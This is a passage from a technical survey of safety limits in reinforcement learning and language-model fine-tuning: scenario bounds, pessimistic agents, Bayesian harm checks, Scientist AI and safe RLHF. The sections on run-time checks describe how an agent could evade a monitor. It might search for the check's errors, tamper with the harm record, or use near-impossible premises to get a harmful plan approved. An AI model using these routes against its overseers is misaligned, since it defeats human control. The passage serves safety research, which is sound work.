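| Campi and Garatti's sum without the factor in front | 8.7% |
| Prashant and Easwaran's corollary | 8.9% |
| Campi and Garatti's theorem | 13.5% |
| Campi and Garatti's own simplified formula | 22.6% |

The corollary omits the factor $\binom{k+m-1}{k}$, which is about 75 billion here. Including it raises the limit by only about five percentage points, because the tail of the sum shrinks so fast. Campi and Garatti proved that no theorem covering every convex problem and every way of discarding samples could give a limit below the one in the second row. The corollary's 8.9% could still be correct, but their theorem does not establish it.

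In other cases the corollary is wrong. With one parameter and no unsafe episodes, it gives $\varepsilon = 0$ for any number of episodes, so 20 crossings of the wet ramp without a slip would imply that the robot can never slip. The theorem gives the correct limit of 13.9% at 95% confidence.

The shorter conference version by Prashant and Easwaran (2026), *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, credits the corollary to two earlier papers, one of them by Xue and colleagues. Their formula, however, is for a single adjustable number, in which case the factor equals 1:

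$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{1}{N}\Bigl(k + \ln\tfrac{1}{\delta} + \sqrt{\ln^2\tfrac{1}{\delta} + 2k\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}}\Bigr) .$$

The corollary drops the logarithm outside the square root, which keeps the limit above zero when $k = 0$. Xue and colleagues arrive at a single number by first using the same samples to fix the certificate's other coefficients, which the theorem does not allow for. They also seem to have miscalculated. For a pendulum with 180 discarded samples out of 10,000 and $\delta = 10^{-12}$, they report a limit of 0.021, but their formula gives 0.031, or 0.021 if the square root is left out.

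A better formula would not fully fix Prashant and Easwaran's guarantee, because their problem does not fit the theorem. In the strip example, moving the strip changes which points it contains, whereas in their optimisation the constraint is that the sampled episode be safe, and the choice of certificate does not affect that. The count $k$ therefore depends on the policy, not the certificate, and the simple count for a fixed policy is enough to limit how often it fails. If the certificates had 11 parameters, the upper value of 0.18 on Ant would correspond to about 127 violations. With that many violations, the limit would be 0.25 using the theorem and 0.16 using the simple count.

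The meaning of the range is also unclear. The first optimisation requires every episode to be safe, so $k_1$ counts the unsafe ones. The second requires every episode to be unsafe, so $k_2$ should count the safe ones. The two counts would then add up to $N$, and since the corollary never gives an $\varepsilon$ below $k/N$, $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ would have to add up to at least 1. On Ant, they add up to 0.52 after the first phase and 0.27 after the second, so $k_2$ must count something else, which the definitions do not explain.

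The theorem that Prashant and Easwaran use gives only upper limits on the risk, so $\varepsilon_1$ is not a lower bound, although they call it one. *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (2026) includes a theorem that gives both upper and lower limits. For a fixed policy with 50 unsafe episodes in 1,000, counting alone gives an interval of 3.1% to 7.5% for the probability of an unsafe episode, with 99.9% confidence in each limit. With 1,000 episodes, such an interval is never wider than about 10 percentage points. Counting alone would therefore have given a narrower interval after the first phase than the reported ranges, which span 30 points on Ant and 27 on CartPole.

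A fall in the violation rate itself would be better evidence for the method. The upper values are lower, which suggests that the rate fell. Prashant and Easwaran plot the actual rate on CartPole alongside their bounds, but the table does not list it for any method.

Testing the certificates on new episodes would give a tighter guarantee. Cannon (2017) proved that solving the problem first and then counting violations on additional samples gives tighter limits than discarding samples greedily or optimally. Here, the test would count how often an episode becomes unsafe after entering the strict region.

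### When the policy or the environment changes

Every limit in this section holds only if the test episodes resemble deployment. Prashant and Easwaran call this assumption "trivial", but it can easily fail in their own second phase, which changes the policy, so the first set of episodes no longer counts as evidence. They recompute the limits after retraining. The new test episodes must also use the ordinary starting states, because tests from the selected difficult starts would measure the risk of a different task.

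Cloete and colleagues calculate how far an old guarantee stretches. Suppose that the new policy never makes any action more than $\rho$ times as likely as the old one did. Over $T$ steps, an unsafe path can then become at most $\rho^T$ times as likely, so

$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}} \le \varepsilon_{\text{old}}\,\rho^{\,T} .$$

Unlike the CVaR adversary's factor, this factor can apply in full at every step. In their experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal within 21 steps without touching a hazard. About 10,000 test episodes gave the original policy an upper limit of 0.9% on the probability of failure. With $\rho = 1.12$, the limit rose to 10%, while the time to the goal fell by only 2%. With $\rho = 1.25$, the limit was too high to be useful. Counts from 1,000 new episodes gave limits of about 2.5% throughout this range, so the actual danger hardly changed. In an episode of 1,000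 steps, even $\rho = 1.005$ would multiply the original limit by 147.

The same bound also applies to changes in the environment. A change in the dynamics multiplies the bound by a factor at every step, but a change in the starting states multiplies it only once. If no starting state becomes more than twice as common, the bound at most doubles. If deployment includes a starting state that never occurs in testing, no finite factor is large enough.

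### Searching for rare failures

Estimating a failure probability by simple counting takes many episodes when failures are rare. Certifying a probability of at most 1 in 10,000, with 99.9% confidence, takes about 69,000 episodes without a failure. This is one reason to search for failures deliberately. *Safety-Critical Scenario Generation Via Reinforcement Learning Based Editing* trains an agent to edit traffic scenes by adding road users or changing their paths. The agent is rewarded for making a scene riskier and for keeping it plausible, and plausibility is scored with a generative model such as a VAE. Prashant and Easwaran's method uses the VAE to propose new states, whereas this method uses it to keep the edited traffic realistic.

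Adding the resulting crashes to an ordinary count would greatly overstate the risk, because the search picks dangerous scenes far more often than they occur on the road. A valid estimate has to weight each kind of situation by its real frequency:

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe}) = \sum_j \Pr(\text{situation } j)\,\Pr(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{situation } j) .$$

Suppose 1% of a robot's episodes start in a difficult region. The designer runs 1,000 episodes from that region, of which 50 are unsafe, and 1,000 from everywhere else, all of them safe. The difficult region's failure probability is then at most 7.5%, which adds at most 0.075 percentage points to the overall failure probability. Episodes that start elsewhere could still fail up to 0.69% of the time, even though none failed in the test. The upper limit on the overall failure probability is therefore about 0.76%, and nine-tenths of it comes from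 the episodes that start outside the difficult region.

Generated scenarios can thus reveal failures and help train the agent to avoid them, but they barely tighten the guarantee. This calculation also assumes that the designer knows the 1% figure and that the generated starts have the same distribution as real difficult ones, and a VAE's decoder doesn't ensure either.

To shrink the larger part of the limit, the designer needs many more ordinary episodes or a proof that whole regions are safe. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann use the second approach in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*. Their method groups states into sets, finds which sets the neural policy could reach, and splits a set when the grouping is too coarse to settle the question. It can derive upper and lower bounds on the probability of failure without sampling episodes. But it analyses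 a model of the environment, so the designer must already know the transition probabilities, which Prashant and Easwaran's agent does not know.

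## Can single actions be checked against the most cautious plausible theory?

The methods described so far mostly constrain a whole policy, usually during training, but a run-time check constrains single actions. An agent proposes an action, and a separate program estimates the probability that it will cause harm and blocks it if the estimate is too high. The true probability is unknown, so a cautious program uses the highest estimate from any credible theory of the world, which makes the worst case again the worst plausible model.

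### An agent that plans for the worst credible model

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, built this kind of caution into the agent itself. Their agent is an idealisation with unlimited computing power. It has a countable list of world models, each of which predicts the next observation and reward from the whole history, and it updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At every step it ranks the models and keeps the most probable ones until their combined posterior probability exceeds a level $\beta$. If three models have posteriors of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, then $\beta = 0.9$ keeps the first two and $\beta = 0.99$ keeps all three. With $\mathcal{M}_\beta$ for the models it keeps and $V_\nu^\pi$ for the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ under model $\nu$, the agent follows

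$$\pi_\beta = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_\beta} V_\nu^\pi .$$

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent avoids disasters because some credible model predicts a low reward after them. The method uses no separate cost or budget.

Such an agent would hardly explore, so Cohen and Hutter added a mentor (a human or a policy known to be safe) who can choose the action instead. The agent also learns a model of the mentor. At each step, it draws one world model and one mentor model at random from its posteriors and computes the reward the mentor would earn under them. It lets the mentor act if that reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero.

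The first main result is that, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually earns at least as much as the mentor's, and the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. The result gives no bound on how long this takes.

The second result is about safety. Let $E$ be any event that has never happened, such as a particular kind of catastrophe. Let $\mu$ be the true environment, and let $\mu_E$ be a model that is identical to $\mu$ until $E$ happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. If $w(\mu_E)$ is the prior probability of that model, then

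$$\Pr(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)} .$$

The proof works because $\mu_E$ and $\mu$ make the same predictions until $E$ happens, so no data before then can count against $\mu_E$ relative to $\mu$. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent probably keeps $\mu_E$ among its models. Any action that causes $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks another action or asks the mentor. The designers don't have to describe $E$ or even think of it.

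The results depend on these assumptions:

- The true environment is on the agent's list of models, and the mentor's true policy is on its list of mentor models.
- The real reward never falls below some positive minimum, so that a predicted reward of zero is worse than anything the agent will experience.
- For the safety result, the list contains every model within certain limits on computing time and memory, and a program can recognise $E$ within similar limits. This ensures that $\mu_E$ is on the list.

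The theorem also doesn't stop the mentor from causing $E$.

The required $\beta$ can be very close to 1. Suppose the prior halves with each extra bit in a model's description, $E$ takes 10 bits to describe, and the true model has a probability of 0.5 after a period under the mentor's control. The catastrophe model then has a probability of about 0.0005, and 99% confidence requires a $\beta$ of about 0.999995.

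At that level the agent also avoids harmless things that are new to it. If a delivery robot has never used a certain lift, some model on its list predicts zero reward forever after the first ride. A lift ride is easier to describe than most catastrophes, so this model has a higher prior than most models that predict a catastrophe. An agent cautious enough to avoid the catastrophe will therefore probably avoid the lift too, until the mentor takes it there.

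The agent can still do better than the mentor with familiar actions. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0.5. In the long run, the agent chooses the better action more than half the time.

### Bounds on the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) moved the caution into a check that can screen the actions of any agent before they are taken. Harm is a yes-or-no event. Each theory $\tau$ gives a probability $h_\tau(x)$ of harm, where $x$ is the proposed action and the situation. After $t$ observations, the theory has posterior probability $p_t(\tau)$. The average of $h_\tau(x)$ over the theories, weighted by $p_t(\tau)$, can be far too low an estimate of the risk if the true theory $\tau^*$ is one that the posterior treats as improbable.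 The check therefore needs an upper bound on $h_{\tau^*}(x)$, and it blocks the action if this bound exceeds a limit $C$.

If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and no two theories make the same predictions, the posterior of the true theory tends to 1. The check can then use the theory $\tilde\tau$ that maximises posterior times harm, $p_t(\tau)\,h_\tau(x)$. Once the true theory has become the most probable one,

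$$h_{\tau^*}(x) \le h_{\tilde\tau}(x) .$$

By definition, $p_t(\tilde\tau)\,h_{\tilde\tau}(x)$ is at least $p_t(\tau^*)\,h_{\tau^*}(x)$. If $\tilde\tau$ has no more posterior probability than the true theory $\tau^*$, it must therefore predict at least as much harm. But the theorem guarantees only that the true theory will have the highest posterior probability at some point, and the check cannot be used to determine whether that has happened yet.

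An agent's data are not independent, because each action depends on what came before, so the true theory may never become the most probable one. For example, if two theories differ only about an action that the check always blocks, no observation can distinguish them. Bengio and colleagues (2024) therefore use a weaker result. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior of the true theory never falls below $\delta$ times its prior. This holds because the inverse of that posterior is never expected to increase, whatever the agent has observed so far. The inverse can therefore reach $1/\delta$ times its starting value with probability at most $\delta$, since a higher probability would push its expected value above its starting value.

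The check therefore considers a credible set $S_\alpha$. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. (Here $\alpha$ is a plausibility cutoff, not the tail mass of CVaR.) If $\alpha < \delta\, p_0(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory is in the set at every step, and

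$$h_{\tau^*}(x) \le \max_{\tau \in S_\alpha} h_\tau(x) .$$

Both bounds require the true theory to have a prior above zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by how well the theory predicted the data, so a theory that starts at zero stays at zero however well it predicts. If the true theory is excluded in this way and the data are independent, the posterior concentrates on the remaining theories closest to the truth, which may predict the observations well and still be wrong about harm.

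### Three theories about one action

Suppose three theories have posteriors of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and predict harm from a proposed action with probabilities of 0.01, 0.10 and 0.90. Averaging gives

$$0.70 \times 0.01 + 0.25 \times 0.10 + 0.05 \times 0.90 = 0.077 .$$

The three terms of this sum are 0.007, 0.025 and 0.045. The third is the largest, so the rule for independent data selects the third theory. The credible set contains every theory whose share is at least the cutoff. The theories' shares are 1, $0.25/0.95 = 0.26$ and 0.05.

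| Rule | Estimated harm | Allowed with a limit of 0.1? |
|---|---|---|
| Average over theories | 0.077 | Yes |
| Theory with the largest posterior times harm | 0.90 | No |
| Credible set, cutoff 0.1 | 0.10 | Yes, exactly at the limit |
| Credible set, cutoff 0.04 | 0.90 | No |

The average understates the danger by a factor of almost 12 if the third theory is true, and the two strict rules overstate it by a factor of 90 if the first is true. The credible-set estimate jumps from 0.10 to 0.90 as the cutoff falls to 0.05, so whether the agent may act depends on the cutoff.

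The confidence level that the theorem guarantees for a given cutoff depends on the prior. If each theory started with a prior of one third, a cutoff of 0.1 guarantees 70% confidence that the true theory always stays in the set, and a cutoff of 0.04 guarantees 88%. For 95%, the cutoff must be below 0.017. If there are thousands of theories, each with a small prior, the cutoff must be far lower for the same confidence.

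Another bound for dependent data uses posterior times harm directly, but it divides the largest product by $\delta\, p_0(\tau^*)$. With 95% confidence and priors of one third, this gives $0.045/0.0167 = 2.7$, which is useless as a limit on a probability because it exceeds 1.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues (2024) tested the rules in a bandit game where higher rewards bring more danger. In each episode, an agent makes up to 25 choices among 10 arms. Each arm has a known list of ten features, each 0 or 1, and a hidden list of ten 0s and 1s determines which features count. An arm's average reward is the number of its 1s that count, and each payout adds random noise to this average. If a payout exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. Each of the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible hidden lists is a theory, and all start with equal probability.

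The agent prefers arms with a high expected reward, and the check forbids any arm whose estimated probability of an explosion exceeds $C$. If the check forbids every arm, the episode ends without harm. Each version of the check ran for 10,000 episodes:

- Averaging over theories led to no explosions when $C$ was small and to frequent ones when $C$ was larger.
- The credible-set rule with a cutoff near 0 rejected almost every action, so the agent had few explosions and little reward.
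- With a cutoff near 1, the credible-set rule rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent.
- At middling cutoffs, the credible-set rule did not clearly beat averaging. Sometimes it had less reward and more explosions, and sometimes the opposite.
- The rule that maximises posterior times harm was about as conservative as the credible set with a low cutoff.

The intermediate cutoffs had no theoretical guarantee. Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem gives 95% confidence only for cutoffs below 0.00005 and no guarantee for cutoffs above about 0.001.

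The game also favours averaging because it draws the hidden list from the same distribution that the agent uses as its prior. When the probability of an explosion, averaged over theories, is 5%, an explosion follows in 5% of such cases. The cautious rule is meant to protect against a prior that gives the true theory too little weight, and this experiment never includes such a prior.

In a separate test where no actions were blocked, the credible-set estimate with a high cutoff was at or above the true harm probability in a large share of cases, far more often than the theorem requires. But for actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, the estimate was usually too low. The overestimates came from less dangerous actions, so a good overall rate can hide underestimates for dangerous actions, where the check matters most.

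### Limits per action and limits in total

One version of the check in the bandit experiment used the true theory, so it made no errors about risk. It still led to many explosions at $C = 0.1$. If every action has a 10% chance of causing harm, the chance of harm within 25 actions is

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^{25} \approx 0.93 .$$

To keep the total risk at 10%, each of the 25 actions could have a risk of at most 0.42%. For 1,000 actions, the limit would be about 0.01% each.

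A cumulative budget is more flexible than a uniform limit on each action. The agent starts with a risk budget of, say, 0.1, and the check subtracts the estimated risk of each action it approves. It blocks any action that would take the remaining budget below zero. The agent could then take 24 actions with a risk of 0.001 each and one with a risk of 0.07, whereas a uniform limit of 0.0042 would forbid the riskier action. If the estimates come from a credible set that contains the truth at every step with probability $1-\delta$, the probability of any harm is at most $0.1 + \delta$. This is an expected-cost constraint with a cost of 1 for harm and a very small budget, but the check enforces it one action at a time.

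Adding up the most cautious estimates can waste much of the budget. In the earlier two-ramp example, only one ramp is wet, and the robot slips on it 20% of the time. The most cautious theory for each ramp is that it is the wet one, so the check would subtract 0.2 twice, even though the total risk is at most 0.2 under any single theory. A better check would keep a running total for each theory and compare the highest total with the budget. The guarantee still holds if the true theory is in the set, because its total can't exceed the highest one.

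Any total allowance eventually runs out, and the agent must then stop or get a new one. Stopping is safe in the bandit game, but it may not be for a car in fast traffic. Safety then also depends, as in DRAC, on whether an action makes later harm unavoidable, which is much harder to predict than the action's immediate effects.

### Scientist AI as a check

These theorems leave open what would compute the probabilities for an AI system that acts in the real world. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a system called Scientist AI, trained to explain data and answer questions with probabilities, not to pursue goals. It has two parts: a world model that generates theories, and an inference machine, a neural network that estimates probabilities by averaging over those theories. One of its intended uses is to check the actions of other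 AI systems in three steps:

1. Generate the plausible interpretations of a safety rule.
2. Estimate the probability that the proposed action violates at least one of them.
3. Reject the action if this probability is above a threshold.

The 2025 proposal extends the caution from theories of the world to readings of the rule. Suppose an agent may not damage customers' property and wants to delete old backup files. If the deletion breaks the rule only under a reading that counts data as property, and that reading has a probability of 10%, averaging over the readings puts the risk of a violation at 10%. If 10% is enough to count as plausible, a check for a violation of *any* plausible reading puts the risk at 100%. Like the credible set, the proposal needs a cutoff for plausibility, because almost any useful action violates some far-fetched reading of some rule.

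It also identifies a weakness in conditional probabilities. The probability of harm given a premise $X$ is a ratio,

$$\Pr(H \mid X) = \frac{\Pr(H \text{ and } X)}{\Pr(X)} ,$$

and this ratio is unreliable if $X$ is nearly impossible. If the two probabilities are 1 and 2 in a billion, the correct answer is 0.5, but an error of 1 in a billion in the numerator can change it to 0 or 1. An agent with conflicting instructions might use such a premise to get a harmful plan approved. Bengio and colleagues (2025) therefore suggest rejecting any query whose premise is too improbable.

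In the short term, the researchers would adapt existing language models to estimate risks and briefly explain their estimates. In the long term, they plan to train a system from scratch so that it does not inherit goals from imitating people. They don't claim that such a check would guarantee safety, especially against an agent that hides its goals. Yoshua Bengio, the machine-learning researcher who leads this work, launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a November 2026 article, described the system as still being built.

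### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

A check is of little use if the predictor behind it deliberately understates danger. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses this risk with two training requirements. First, the training data must separate facts from claims, so an article that states X is recorded as "this author wrote X", and the predictor has to work out whether X is true. Second, training must never reward the predictor for what happens after people use its answers, so that it can learn to predict consequences without gaining anything by causing them.

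The check compares the probability of a harmful event $H$ if the system releases an answer or action with the probability if it withholds it:

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} \Pr(H \mid \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} \Pr(H \mid \text{withhold}), \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} .$$

If $\Delta$ reaches a threshold, the system withholds. Because $\Delta$ is a comparison, the system doesn't have to refuse everything in situations that are dangerous anyway. But the limit is relative, so a threshold of 0.7 allows an action that doubles the odds of harm, whether that raises the probability from one in a million to two in a million or from 50% to 67%. The comparison also assumes that withholding is the conservative choice, which it may not be in an emergency.

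The probabilities in this formula approximate the posterior average, not the prediction of the most cautious theory. In the three-theory example, the check would use 0.077 instead of 0.90. The 2026 paper relies on a conservative threshold to compensate, so its check lacks the protection that the credible set offers when an improbable theory is true.

Bengio and colleagues (2026) separate the limit on each release from the limit on the whole deployment. If 25 releases each double the odds and the increases add up on the logit scale, a risk of one in a million becomes a risk of 97%. They suggest dividing a total allowance among the releases or keeping a running risk budget, but leave the details to future work. Even with an ideal predictor, their argument assumes that separate approvals add up to an acceptable total risk.

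Their main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose approvals push the total risk over the limit:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}} .$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the highest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they score on the training objective. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can raise that share. The theorem follows almost directly from these definitions, so its usefulness depends on whether the two numbers are small.

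The argument for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a chatbot gradually harms 100 users, which requires the predictor to wrongly approve 100 critical messages to each. If each error independently had a 1% chance, the probability of all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. The paper presents this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. Errors in neural networks are often far from independent, as shown by the ensembles that agreed but were wrong. If 1% of predictors had a general blind spot for slow manipulation, about 1% would be dangerous. Neither $R_{\text{shell}}$ nor $C_{\text{bad}}$ can be computed directly in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors in tests would show that they are common, but finding none would not prove that they are rare.

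### Computing the posterior

The bandit has only ten features, so the check can list all 1,024 theories. With 40 features there would be about a trillion, and there are far too many theories of the real world to list. Bengio and colleagues (2024) suggest training a neural network to approximate the posterior, but note that finding the credible set is much harder than approximating the posterior.

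Random sampling from the posterior has a 95% chance of finding a theory with a posterior probability of 0.05 within 59 samples. For a theory at the bandit's cutoff for 95% confidence, about 0.00005, the same chance requires about 60,000 samples. The theories that matter most to a cautious check are often improbable but alarming, so the program has to search for them deliberately. If the search misses the true theory, the guarantee fails without warning.

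More data do not always help either, because some simple theories may fit even an unlimited dataset and still predict harm from harmless actions. A check that blocks those actions also blocks the data that would refute the theories. Bengio and colleagues (2024) suggest having a mentor demonstrate safe behaviour, as in Cohen and Hutter's work. No one has yet bounded how much useful activity such a check would prevent.

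### An agent that looks for errors

A check that is accurate on average can still fail against an agent that searches for its mistakes. If the check catches 99% of harmful actions and the agent submits 1,000 different ones, about ten will pass, and the chance that at least one passes is over 99.99%. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training that rewards the agent for getting tasks approved and done will favour actions whose harm the estimator underestimates, just as policy training favours actions whose cost the critics underestimate.

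An agent could also tamper with the record of harm. The theories "harm has occurred" and "the system has recorded harm" make the same predictions as long as the recording works, so data cannot favour the right one. Under the wrong theory, an agent that disables the record would look safe. A large enough credible set contains both theories, so the check can block the first attempt at tampering if the right theory counts tampering as harmful.

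Calibrating the threshold on past data does not solve the problem of search. Ray (2026) points out in *What Can Be Enforced?* that blocking an action can change what the agent proposes next, so error rates measured on a fixed set of proposals may not hold in actual use. Bengio and colleagues (2026) exclude hostile queries and the safety of agents built around their predictor from their argument.

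An operator could limit the search by stopping the agent after its first rejected proposal. A harmful plan would then have a 1% chance of passing the check, instead of being almost certain to pass. But if the check also rejected one harmless action in 20, it would end half of all runs within 14 actions, even if the agent proposed nothing dangerous.

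## Have these limits been applied to language models and the agents built on them?

Yes, but the evidence is limited. Researchers have fine-tuned language models under limits on harm and added run-time checks to agents, using models with at most about nine billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. In most of this work, "worst case" means the most harmful responses of one language model, as scored by another model.

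### Safe RLHF

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. Treated as a reinforcement learning agent, it observes the prompt and the text so far, and its action is the next token, so one response is one episode. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Reinforcement learning then fine-tunes the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model.

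Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated helpfulness from harm. Annotators ranked responses on each quality independently and also labelled every response harmful or harmless. A reward model learned helpfulness, and a cost model $C$ learned harm. For a pair in which $y_w$ is more harmful than $y_l$, the cost model's training loss is

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(C(y_w) - C(y_l)\bigr) - \log\sigma\bigl(s_w C(y_w)\bigr) - \log\sigma\bigl(s_l C(y_l)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} ,$$

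where $s$ is 1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. The first term gives the more harmful response a higher cost. The other two push harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it.

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, they used the multiplier method to limit the average cost instead. Over three rounds of training on Alpaca-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, the share of responses to their test prompts that people labeled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%.

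A limit on average cost is weaker for language models than in robotics, because harmless responses have negative costs. Markov's inequality therefore does not apply, and the limit does not restrict how harmful a few responses can be. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this problem "safety compensation". In their example, two responses have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second response is harmful. They also started with a model whose average cost was within the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under that limit did not make it safer.

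Their remedy, RePO, penalises $\mathbb{E}[C^+]$, so harmless responses count as zero and cannot offset harmful ones. This is Moghimi and Ávila Pires's limit on expected excess with a budget of zero. The number of unsafe responses fell during training. But the multiplier in this formulation can only rise while any unsafe response remains, so someone has to decide when to stop.

The limit on the average remains a common starting point. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) presents it as the basic formulation.

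### Confidence in the average

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address the uncertainty that comes from estimating the average on a finite set of prompts. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains with the constraint

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[C] + K\,\hat{\mathbb{S}}[C] \le d ,$$

where $\hat{\mathbb{S}}$ is the standard deviation of the costs and $K$ shrinks as the number of samples grows. It then computes an upper confidence bound on the mean cost from prompts it has set aside, and returns no model if the bound exceeds the limit.

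HC-RLHF's constraint looks like Canary's, but Canary's margin covers variation between episodes, so it does not shrink as data accumulate. The margin in HC-RLHF's final test covers only error in the estimated mean. With 4,000 test prompts and 90% confidence, it is about 2% of one standard deviation, so a model with rare but very harmful responses can still pass.

GPT-4 compared responses to 100 prompts from versions of LLaMA3.2-3B trained with HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF. It judged the HC-RLHF response less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29. At the two strictest of five cost limits, HC-RLHF produced a model within the limit and Safe RLHF did not, with one run each. In 30 runs with a smaller model, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe one. Those runs resampled the same data, but even if they are treated as independent, the failure rate could be as high as 9.5%, just under the permitted 10%.

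### Limits on the most harmful responses

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replace the average with a comparison of whole cost distributions. Let $Q_\pi(q)$ be the cost that a share $q$ of the tuned model's responses do not exceed, and $Q_{\text{ref}}(q)$ the same for the original model. Their method, RAD, requires

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\bigl(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\pi(q)\bigr)^+ dq \;\ge\; \kappa .$$

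The weights $w$ work as in SRCPO's spectral risk measures. Equal weights treat all responses alike, and putting all the weight on the highest costs gives a CVaR version. The aim is first-order stochastic dominance, meaning the tuned model's cost is no higher than the original's at any $q$.

The formula does not enforce dominance, because it counts improvements and ignores deteriorations. Suppose the original model's cost is always 0 and $\kappa = 10$. A tuned model that has a cost of −20 in 90% of responses and 100 in the other 10% scores 18 with equal weights, so it passes. Its mean cost is −8, so Safe RLHF with a limit of −10 would reject it. With equal weights, RAD's constraint is always weaker than the matching limit on the mean. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if the deteriorations vanish, and report that these typically approach zero as training converges.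 The CVaR version, applied to the worst tenth of responses, would reject the model in this example.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B with human judgements from the BeaverTails dataset, using $\kappa = 10$ for RAD and a limit of −10 for Safe RLHF. The table gives averages over three runs. Cost differences are relative to Safe RLHF, so a negative number means RAD had the lower cost, but the scale is arbitrary. The last two columns show how often GPT-4o-mini judged RAD's response less or more harmful than Safe RLHF's on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests absent from training.

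| RAD weights | Safe responses | Mean cost difference | Weighted cost difference | Less harmful | More harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | −7.9 | −7.9 | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| CVaR | 97% | +12.5 | −56.6 | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Exponential | 96% | −8.2 | −22.2 | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| Power | 96% | +3.5 | −9.5 | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| One quantile (VaR) | 88% | +66.1 | +3.0 | 39.6% | 31.8% |

Of Safe RLHF's responses, 93% were safe. The CVaR version had a clearly lower tail and a higher mean, as expected from constraining the tail instead of the average. It also won fewer helpfulness comparisons than Safe RLHF. However, the first three columns of results come from the same cost model that guided the training. On HarmBench, with an independent judge, the CVaR version led by less than four percentage points, and its win rate varied by about eight points between runs.

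*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses CVaR as the objective and sets no budget. For each prompt, training raises the average score of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of responses. The model receives $\alpha$ as an input, so a user can choose how cautious it is without retraining. In tests on Pythia and Llama models with up to eight billion parameters, a single model trained this way performed almost as well as models trained separately for each $\alpha$.

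This objective averages the CVaR over prompts, so it has the same weakness as WCSAC's average over starting states. If one prompt in a thousand always produces a dangerous answer, that prompt has only a thousandth of the weight. The score also includes the penalty for departing from the original model, so a response can fall into the "worst" fraction because it is unusual rather than harmful.

### A budget for each response

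*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes InferenceGuard, a system that steers a language model while it writes and leaves the model itself unchanged. InferenceGuard tracks the remaining safety budget, as Sauté RL does, and uses a small critic to help search over possible continuations. Costs are never negative, so a harmless sentence cannot offset a harmful one.

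In theory, exhausting the budget carries an infinite penalty, so any policy with a finite expected penalty has zero probability of exhausting it. This is the "almost surely" in the title. In practice, the penalty is finite, the critic is an approximation and the search covers few continuations. With InferenceGuard, 91.04% of responses were safe for Alpaca-7B, which had not been trained with Safe RLHF, and 100% were safe for Beaver-7B-v3, the model from Safe RLHF's third round.

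### Several reward models

Researchers have applied worst-model methods to language models mainly through the reward. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes earlier work that trains an ensemble of reward models and uses the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) also optimises the lowest reward in an ensemble. Both approaches guard against responses whose rewards are overestimated, but they set no limit on harm.

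The equivalent method for harm would train several cost models and require the average cost to stay within budget under each. None of the fine-tuning methods above does this. It would help when one cost model misses a kind of harm that others detect, but not when all of them miss it.

### CORA: a calibrated threshold for phone agents

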